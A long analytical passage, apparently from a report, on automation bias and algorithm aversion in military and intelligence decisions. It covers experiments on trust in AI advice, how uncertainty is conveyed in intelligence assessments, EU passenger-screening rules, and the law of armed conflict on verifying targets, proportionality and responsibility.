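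Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers on AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The description of the adviser's testing mainly influenced people who already had a fairly good opinion of AI. Test results may therefore do little to persuade the military officers who distrust a tool most.

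### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

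| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change when the AI's advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice on receiving it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% make over-reliance look rarer than it was. They are percentages of 516 and 1,592 rounds, totals that match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The estimates in the bottom row come from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, and they are about twice as high. Cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, though this comparison rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets.

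The third row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count everyone who did not change their answer after correct advice as rejecting it, and conclude that both groups were equally averse to algorithms. But the totals suggest that this count includes people whose first answer was already right, and who had no reason to change it. If 100 people receive correct advice and 80 of them had already answered correctly, this method records 80 rejections even if the other 20 all accept the advice.

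Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so they probably had fewer wrong answers to correct. If so, they may have been more willing to take good advice, even though both groups left the same share of answers unchanged. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the tool from confidence in one's own answer. The same problem undermines their finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

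The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-founded trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. In real use, officers who respond to test results will do better only if the results are accurate and apply to their situation.

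It is not clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and had taken courses on using it, but once the statistical model included group membership, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The model could detect only a steady rise or fall, so it may have missed the hump-shaped pattern from the larger survey. General military training, or the kind of person who gets into West Point, could also explain the difference.

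The public survey dates from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task had not changed. But in those three years many people used chatbots and saw them make things up, which could have made anyone more careful. The experiment also couldn't measure omission errors. When participants received no advice, they went on to the next aircraft, so the experiment couldn't show whether silence from a tool would have made them less alert.

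### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

An Israeli experiment published in July 2026 suggests the opposite. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of an AI targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They had to decide whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human analysts.

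Shereshevsky helped conduct a study, reported in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than when it came from a machine. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars who assume that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends.

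That is a useful challenge to the assumption, but approving fewer strikes is algorithm aversion only if the AI's intelligence was at least as good as the analysts'. If officers have less reason to trust the system, demanding more evidence before killing bystanders is ordinary caution. The comparison also can't show whether officers trusted both sources too much. Suppose the evidence justified 20 of 100 proposed strikes, and officers approved 40 when the intelligence came from the AI and 50 when it came from analysts. They would have trusted the AI less than the analysts, but still approved twice as many AI-based strikes as the evidence justified.

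*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian test of whether on-screen labels change a decision to shoot. In 2024, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 short video clips through the sights of a simulated remote weapon. In each clip, a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, approached friendly troops. The trainees could fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and in some of these clips the labels were wrong.

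The labels made no statistically significant difference, either by misleading the trainees when wrong or by helping them when correct. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel sure of what they can see.

Trainees could feel sure and still be wrong. In one set of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. If the published results for the clearer footage are read as an ordinary logistic regression, they imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when he held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he held a camera. An accurate label could have helped a great deal, so ignoring it may have been under-reliance. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. An accurate label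 could have raised or lowered that 29% by about nine percentage points without the change being statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that trainees may have ignored the labels because they had been warned that some would be wrong. But Skitka's students received much the same warning and still followed most of the wrong instructions, so the warning can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the results differ

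Workload is one likely reason for the difference. Skitka's students steered constantly while watching a map and four gauges, whereas the Australian trainees had one scene to watch and one decision to make. The trainees could also check a label without extra effort, because it was attached to the object they were already looking at. Parasuraman and Manzey's account and Lyell and Coiera's account would both predict this difference. It suggests that a soldier who ignores labels in a quiet simulation might follow them while also answering the radio.

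Time pressure probably has a similar effect when checking takes time. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. This is not necessarily bias, because they could see less for themselves and so had reason to change their answers.

The Israeli results suggest that high stakes make people more cautious about machines, but in that experiment, rejecting the tool's advice also meant not killing anyone. An officer who refuses may distrust the AI, or may just be less willing to kill on its advice. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the system warn that a target is probably civilian. An officer who distrusts AI in general would tend to ignore the warning, whereas one who is reluctant to kill would accept it.

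Experience with a tool can lead people to trust it too much or too little. An analyst who has seen it give a thousand correct answers has a reason to stop checking, and one who has just seen it make an embarrassing mistake may reject its next ten correct answers. A survey with ten or twelve decisions can't reproduce the long run of correct answers, which is the more worrying situation for a targeting unit that uses the same system every day.

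People may also behave differently in a survey than in a war. Participants in the Israeli experiment had no commander waiting for more targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli army used the Lavender system in Gaza with "little human oversight". The military says trained people make its targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. The experiment can't settle that dispute. It shows that Israeli soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's intelligence when they have time to consider it. An army would need records of real approvals and refusals to learn what happens when soldiers don't have that time.

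### Explanations and confidence scores

Many designers hope that people will rely on a tool more sensibly if it explains its output. The evidence is mixed. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them tell good advice from bad.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easier. Their participants solved mazes with help from an AI. In hard mazes, they followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the proposed route easy to check. This supports Lyell and Coiera's point about the effort verification takes.

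A targeting officer can check an explanation like "called this number on these four dates", but she can only accept or reject "high risk because of communication patterns". The extra detail in the Israeli study closed the gap between AI and human intelligence, but that improved decisions only if it led officers to approve the right strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

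A tool can also display a confidence score with each output. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that these scores helped people to trust a model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Someone who sees a low score still needs information the tool lacks, or she will only be replacing a doubtful answer with a guess.

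A confidence score is also an output that can be wrong. If a tool is right in only 70% of the cases where it displays 90% confidence, the score will make officers rely on the tool too much. Before it lets anyone act on the scores, a force should compare them with results from its own operations.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An officer can also record her own answer before seeing the tool's recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design in a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, along with one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

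Committing to a first answer can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

A remedy that makes people accept less advice, whether right or wrong, reduces overtrust but increases undertrust. If a tool gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for example, people will reject more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

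| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Own decision first | 3 | 18 | 21 |

In this example, deciding first prevents three mistakes but causes nine, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a recommendation to attack, but probably not of one to reread an intercepted message.

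Participants in the aircraft experiments also had to answer before they saw any advice, so the results may underestimate how much people rely on tools that display a recommendation at once. An officer who receives a face alert has no earlier answer to record, but a police force could use a weaker version of this procedure by showing her the two photographs without the similarity score and asking whether they match. She would still know that the software had selected the pair, but not how high it had scored them.

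### Offering options instead of an answer

French and Lindsay propose that military AI should generate options and leave the choice to people. They argue that machines inherit their makers' biases, and that officers who only watch a machine decide may lose the ability to decide for themselves. An officer planning a route, for example, could receive several options instead of one recommendation.

This design proposal rests mainly on argument and has much less experimental support than deciding first. It would make the officer compare alternatives, the step people omit according to the shortcut account. But a tool that has misidentified a school as a barracks will produce several plans for attacking a school, and the officer may spend her time comparing weapons instead of questioning the target. The list should therefore include doing nothing, and she should be able to add her own option. The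 proposal also suits planning better than identification, because an aircraft is either friendly or hostile and offering both answers doesn't help the officer.

People who distrust a tool may be more willing to use it if they can adjust its answer. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. An analyst could adjust an estimate of the number of vehicles in a convoy this way, but a decision to attack doesn't allow small adjustments.

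### Reminders, second people and accountability

Organisations often choose cheaper remedies, such as a reminder to check or a second signature. Skitka tested several of these in another experiment with 144 students, using the same simulator. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, others learned that they must, and the rest learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

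Neither the reminder nor the second person had a significant effect, and the order to verify did not clearly help. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

The result for pairs is relevant to the EU rule that two people must verify certain biometric matches. In the experiment, the second student helped to watch the screen but also had arithmetic to do, and only the first could press the buttons. Two officers might well do better than the student pairs if they compare the faces separately, without knowing each other's answers, but if they look at the same alert together, each may assume that the other is checking it.

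Holding people accountable for their decisions has a similarly uncertain effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this link only afterwards, and it may exist because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

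Some of the pilots also remembered instrument readings that would have supported their decision but had never appeared. An officer who says after a mistaken arrest that she compared the photographs may sincerely believe it even if she didn't. A log of which images she opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than her memory.

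## Weighing automated findings in intelligence analysis

Unlike an officer who receives a facial recognition alert, a minister who reads an intelligence assessment may not know that one of its findings came from software, because several people may have rewritten the finding before it reaches her. Any of them can leave out a doubt that an earlier reader noted.

### How uncertainty gets lost

Suppose an army intercepts a phone call, and software translates one sentence as "the launcher is in the lorry". A second program links the phone to a man who drives for a rocket unit. A third identifies his lorry parked at a farm in a drone image. An analyst reports that the unit probably has a launcher at the farm. Her manager drops "probably" when shortening this for a daily summary, so the minister reads that there is a launcher at the farm. If the software had mistranslated a local word for a water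 pump, nobody reading the summary could tell.

If three programs are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 73% of cases. Some products combine such programs. Palantir's MetaConstellation, as Wood and colleagues describe it, combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with social media posts. Separate models identify vehicles in images and search text for people and places, and the company says users can ask questions in plain English. The user may see one answer without knowing how many models contributed to it.

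Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied how automated findings should reach senior British officials. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, they propose that analysts simplify the technical information in stages. The analyst first reduces error rates and details of the training data to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency. She then combines these into one rating, which helps her choose the wording of the assessment.

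Some simplification is necessary, since a busy official can't use a page of error rates. But a single rating doesn't show why a finding is doubtful, and the official needs to know that to decide what to do next. For example, a doubtful translation needs a linguist, and a doubtful image needs another drone flight. Hughes and colleagues would make the technical details available on request, but that helps only officials who know to ask.

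### Likelihood and confidence

The likelihood of a judgement is the probability that it is true, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. Suppose two analysts each estimate that a phone-linking program's latest result is 70% likely to be right. One has checked 1,000 past results and found 700 correct, and the other has checked ten and found seven. If the next three results are wrong, the first estimate stays at about 70%, but the second falls to 54%. The first analyst had reason for much higher confidence, although both gave the same likelihood.

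The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), says reports should explain both the likelihood of each major judgement and the analyst's confidence in the basis for it. Analysts who express likelihood in words must use terms from a fixed scale, which gives each term a percentage range. The directive also allows a second set of terms with the same ranges, such as "probable" for "likely".

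| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts also must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". The analyst should write that an attack is unlikely, then state her confidence and the reasons for it in another sentence.

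The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, describes agencies using different criteria and apparently choosing "moderate" for most reports. It also notes that likelihood and confidence are related. Calling an invasion almost certain, but with low confidence, makes no sense because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

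A voice-matching program's score of 0.9 may measure only how similar two recordings are, so the analyst can't report it as a 90% likelihood that the same person is speaking.

### Two reports from one source

Suppose a program identifies a voice on an intercepted call as an enemy commander's, and one agency reports that he called from a certain village. A second agency feeds the same identification into its own software, which links the phone to the commander and tracks it to the village. An analyst at headquarters now has an intercept report and a phone-tracking report that agree. Both depend on the same voice identification, so their agreement is not further evidence that the caller was the commander, although it can look like corroboration.

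Before she saw either report, she thought there was a 10% chance that the commander was in the village, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the program names him in 80% of cases when he is there and 10% of cases when he is not. A report naming him then multiplies the odds by eight:

1/9 × 8 = 8/9, or a probability of 47%.

If she treats the second report as independent and equally reliable, she multiplies by eight again:

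8/9 × 8 = 64/9, or a probability of 88%.

On the US scale, the judgement has gone from "roughly even chance" to "very likely" without any new evidence. If the systems are only partly dependent, so that the second repeats the first one's answer half of the time and otherwise works independently with the same error rates, the correct figure is 59%.

Different agencies may also buy the same model, or models trained on the same recordings, so their systems can make the same mistake even on separate calls. Hughes and colleagues warn that a biased model can also influence what data an agency collects next. If software marks a village as suspicious, for example, the army may send more drones there, and the extra footage will give the software more to flag.

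Under Directive 203, reports should identify their underlying sources and methods. To show when findings share a source, reports would have to name the original recording and the version of the program, since a label like "signals intelligence" is too broad. An agency could then adopt a simple rule that findings from the same recording count as one source. Shared training data is harder to trace, so someone would still have to judge how independent two models are.

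### Testing a rule for thinking

Intelligence agencies also have rules for how analysts should reason, which they call structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An analyst using it goes through these steps:

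1. List all the plausible hypotheses and the relevant evidence.
2. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence.
3. Mark whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove items that do not help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on particular assumptions, and list future events that would change it.

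In the farm example, a camouflage net over the lorry might be hiding a launcher, or a pump whose owner fears thieves. An analyst who already believes there is a launcher might count the net as proof, but under analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) she would remove it from the evidence because it fits both explanations.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) was popular for years before anyone tested it properly. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to use ACH after half a day of training or to work without a set method. Each analyst then had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 items of evidence and the tribes' shares of the population.

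| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence distinguished between tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Some rows have smaller totals because not everyone left enough information to score.

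Analysts needed the population shares to identify the most probable tribe, the Conda, which had a probability of 46%. The published probabilities imply that the 12 items of evidence supported the Conda and the Acanda about equally. But the Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%, so the Conda were much more probable. ACH has no step for such base rates, and analysts who used it mostly left them out.

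The experiment had too few participants to rule out a considerable benefit or harm to accuracy. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it after brief training. It also supplied all four hypotheses, whereas in real work ACH might be most useful for making an analyst think of the water pump at all. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that does not help with a neat problem is unlikely to help with a messy one.

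Among the same analysts, the ACH group gave probabilities that were less coherent and slightly less accurate. In 2020 Enide Maegherman and colleagues tested 191 law students on a criminal case and found that ACH made no difference to their choice of evidence or their final view of the suspect's guilt. The students looked more for evidence that might clear the suspect whether or not they used ACH.

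A later exercise with 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets casts doubt on whether the problem ACH is meant to solve is common. Two-thirds weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis, and only about a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. Almost everyone who weighed both kinds changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted just the contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes, changed theirs, but that group had only nine people.

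An agency that requires a technique may therefore be replacing a better habit with a worse one. ACH still leaves a written table that a colleague can check, but the ACH group often drew conclusions that did not follow from their own tables. A step for base rates would be an obvious improvement, but agencies should test it before requiring it.

### Fixed criteria for air passengers

The European Union has stricter rules for automated searches of airline passenger records. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send these records to a government unit in each member state, which uses software to compare them with databases of wanted people and with criteria that may indicate terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian rights group challenged the national law that applied the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice left the directive in force but interpreted it narrowly.

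The units must fix their criteria in advance and may not use machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court ruled this out partly because the directive calls the criteria "pre-determined". It added that if a program is opaque, nobody may be able to find out why it flagged a passenger, which could make human review pointless and prevent the passenger from challenging the result effectively. The criteria must also take account of circumstances in the passenger's favour, and must not discriminate, even indirectly, on grounds such as ethnic origin or religion.

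An official must then review every hit individually, using objective written criteria, and the unit must keep a record. The unit may pass on only results that support a reasonable suspicion. If the official's conclusion differs from the software's, the authorities must prefer the official's.

In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected at least five out of every six people the software identified. Suppose the software flags 600 passengers, of whom 100 deserve further investigation. If reviewers keep 90 of those and wrongly keep 25 of the others, they pass on 115 names, of which 78% deserve attention instead of 17%. To do this, they must read 600 files, and they miss ten people who deserve investigation. The 475 people they rightly clear avoid investigation, but an official has still looked through their travel records.

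The Court accepted the high rate of false hits because the system had already helped to identify dangerous passengers, and said that the system's suitability depended essentially on the human review. This reasoning is open to Green's objection to relying on human oversight, although the Court also required regular updates to the criteria to reduce false hits. The rejection rate also leaves out any dangerous passengers the software missed.

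Fixed criteria let a court see, years later, exactly why the software flagged someone. They also give smugglers time to change their routes before officials update the criteria, whereas a system that kept learning might adapt sooner. The exact scope of the Court's ban on self-learning systems is uncertain. The Court's wording seems to let a unit train a model once, have people check it and then prevent it from changing, but the Court's concern about opacity would still apply. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, describes that wording as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria, which would make the ban broader.

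### How officials and analysts treat AI findings

Hughes and colleagues consulted 30 people in interviews and focus groups, mainly analysts and government officials. They also gave 16 senior British officials a fictional election-security crisis, with findings from an imaginary machine-learning system. The officials questioned these findings much more than they normally would other intelligence. They wanted support from sources that did not use AI, and trusted the software more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They considered its findings a good reason to investigate but not enough to justify high-stakes action.

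The officials' caution resembles that of security professionals in the forecasting experiments. But the officials knew that researchers were watching, and the exercise did not measure whether their caution led to better decisions. Asking for non-AI evidence is a good defence against false corroboration, although finding it by hand can use up the time that the software saved. Analysts who refuse to use AI may also miss connections in data that they have no time to read.

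Some managers have been even more cautious. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that they banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. Even summarising carries a risk, because a summary can easily drop a word like "probably".

Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that analysts may give AI-written text too much weight because it sounds authoritative, especially when they are short of time. She offers no experiment to show how often this happens. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory say it remains unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information that such models generate.

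Both worries could be justified. The officials in the British exercise knew the findings came from AI. If an analyst adopts a fluent AI draft as her own, the official who reads it has no such warning. Pfaff would require analysts to mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts they used. She also recommends using several models, which Hughes and colleagues suggest too, but this helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

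Current standards mostly predate these problems. The US director of national intelligence reapproved Directive 203 in June 2023, according to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive's requirements on sources and uncertainty cover AI-assisted reports, but it has no separate test for a model's output. British analysts follow the Common Analytical Standards, which require work to be rigorous, objective and auditable, among other things. These standards originated in the 2004 Butler Review, which found that several key judgements about Iraqi weapons did not reflect the limits of the intelligence. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues recommended new guidance on AI-related uncertainty and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems. Pfaff wrote in June 2026 that existing policy and tradecraft still did not explain how to validate a machine's judgements.

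In October 2024 the Biden administration prohibited US agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to the reader. Ujasusi Blog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026) reports that the CIA has since produced its first report written entirely by AI, which its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April 2026. Directive 203 also calls for an explanation of the analyst's confidence. If no analyst wrote the report, someone would have to examine the evidence before they could give that explanation.

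## Approving a target: legal tests and numerical limits

When an intelligence analyst reports that a man probably belongs to an armed group, an officer considering an attack on him must decide whether "probably" is enough and how many other deaths would be acceptable. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers both questions. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but they accept many of its rules as customary law, and similar customary rules apply in wars against armed groups.

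### Four tests for one target

Suppose one program gives a man a score of 87 out of 100 for belonging to an armed group, and another tracks his phone to a three-storey house at night. Before approving a strike, an officer has to establish that the man is a lawful target, deal with any doubt about that, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and take precautions.

Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities at the time. No military advantage can outweigh this rule. An armed group that governs territory employs police officers, clerks and nurses as well as fighters. The ICRC holds that only members whose continuing job is to fight may be attacked at any time, while the United States takes a broader view of membership. A program can therefore correctly identify a man as a member without showing that it is lawful to attack him.

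*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such tools into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In this example, lawyers must decide which kinds of member are lawful targets. Analysts must decide whether this man is one of them, which is the only question the score of 87 might help answer. Someone must also confirm that the person in the house is him and not a cousin who has borrowed his phone.

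If the officer is still in doubt, Article 50(1) requires her to treat the man as a civilian. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article gives a percentage. When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The US defence department long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023 it changed its manual, which now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

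How much doubt is acceptable seems to depend partly on how much harm a delay could cause. An officer may have to act on limited evidence against a man who is aiming a rocket at a town, but if he is asleep, she can usually take another day to look for corroboration.

Article 51(5)(b) then prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This proportionality test is a standard, and it is difficult to apply because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. If the officer expects eight neighbours to die, she has to ask what killing this man would achieve. Killing the only engineer who can repair the group's rockets may achieve much more than killing a recruit who guards a gate.

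Under Article 57, she must do everything feasible to verify the target. She must also choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, give a warning if circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Even if eight deaths would not be excessive, she must avoid them if feasible, for example by using a smaller bomb or waiting until the man is driving alone.

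| Test | Articles of Additional Protocol I | What the law settles in advance | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful target | 48, 51(2)–(3), 52(2) | No attacks on civilians or civilian objects | Whether this person or building meets the definition |
| Doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | A doubtful target counts as civilian | How much uncertainty amounts to doubt |
| Excessive harm | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | No attack if the expected harm is excessive | What the advantage is worth and how much harm is too much |
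| Precautions | 57(2)–(3) | Verify, reduce harm, cancel if the facts change | What is feasible |

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026) predicts that AI will make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective. That is plausible for estimates of how many people are in a house, because an army can check them against later counts. But an army cannot use counts to determine whether eight deaths are too many for an attack on one gate guard.

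### The reasonable commander

An officer has to make these decisions without knowing how the attack will turn out, so courts judge her on the information she had. An early authority is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in 1944. He believed that Soviet forces were close behind, so he had his troops destroy homes across the region and force out their residents, but the Soviet pursuit never came. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this one, because he could honestly have concluded, from the situation as it appeared to him, that the destruction was necessary.

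The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more demanding test in 2003, when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In one attack, shells hit a football match where many soldiers were present. The judges held that attacking a crowd of about 200 people, including numerous children, would still clearly be excessive.

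Lawyers call this the "reasonable commander" test. The name comes from a phrase that a committee used in 2000 when it reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the same tribunal's prosecutor. An honest belief alone does not satisfy the test. An officer who sincerely trusts a targeting program, but has never asked how often it is wrong, has not made reasonable use of the information available to her.

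The ICRC holds that a commander who relies solely on one tool's output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to meet the obligation to assess information from all available sources. It adds that users must be able to judge the tool's limits in the situation at hand and to disregard its recommendations. To rely reasonably on the score for the man in the house, the officer would need to know how often similar scores have proved correct, and for what kinds of people. She would also need some evidence that did not come from the same phone records, and a recent check that he was still there. If she had no time for any of this and the man posed no immediate threat, it would be hard to call an attack reasonable.

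In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that when lawyers apply the "reasonable commander" test, they imagine a decision-maker who is rational, unbiased and in control of the technology. Her example is a system that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian because its training data didn't include his gait, and an officer who already finds him suspicious is unlikely to notice the mistake. A court that asks what a reasonable commander would have done may excuse the error if most commanders would have made it too.

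### Who answers for a wrong strike

If the man turns out to have been a schoolteacher, the law on the state's responsibility is fairly clear. A state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, including those that involve AI (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). Article 91 of the protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it.

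Individual guilt is harder to establish, and writers disagree about whether software creates a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is to blame. The ICRC holds that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and remains with the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks, along with their superiors. But it accepts that the way these tools work may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible.

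War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who honestly thought she was attacking a fighter did not intend to attack a civilian. The analyst who passed on the score, the engineer who trained the model and the general who bought it may each have contributed a little to the attack without knowing that the man attacked was innocent.

Some of the officers who approved targets may have been reckless. The Galić judges held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as wilful, though a merely negligent one cannot. An officer who knows that a tenth of the names on a list are wrong, and approves them all without looking, might be reckless. However, courts do not all apply the same mental standard, and no international court has yet settled how that standard applies to the use of a targeting tool.

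Another answer is command responsibility. Under Articles 86 and 87, commanders must prevent and punish breaches by people under their control. A superior is also responsible if he had information that should have led him to conclude that a breach was coming and did not do what he feasibly could to stop it. This fits a commander who ignores reports that a tool keeps flagging ambulance crews. It fits less well when the subordinates made honest mistakes, because they may not have committed a crime that he could have prevented. In that case a prosecutor would do better to look at the commander's own orders, such as an instruction to approve targets without checking the evidence.

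### What a casualty limit delegates

Commanders can also set a numerical limit. US forces have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must ask someone more senior for approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to The New York Times, air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them. In 2016, USA Today reported that officers in some areas of Iraq and Syria could consider attacks on Islamic State that might kill up to ten civilians.

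These limits delegate authority to approve strikes. With a limit of ten, a local commander can approve a strike estimated to cause eight deaths but must send one estimated to cause twelve to headquarters. Because the limit is a rule, nobody has to argue about who decides, and senior officers see the cases most likely to cause a scandal.

The limit does not determine whether a strike is lawful, so the local commander still has to take precautions and apply the proportionality test to every strike, including those well below the limit. Killing eight civilians to destroy a single rifle would be excessive, though it falls within the limit. A strike that killed twelve might not be excessive if it stopped an attack on a city. A limit may also be much stricter than the law. For example, a force that needs the support of local people may set it at zero.

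Officers also compare the limit with an estimate of civilian deaths made before the strike, which assumes that analysts have identified the target correctly. If the man in the house is a schoolteacher, the strike has no military advantage and even one expected civilian death is too many. An officer who sees "8, limit 10" on a screen cannot tell from those figures how likely such a mistake is.

### What is known about Gospel and Lavender

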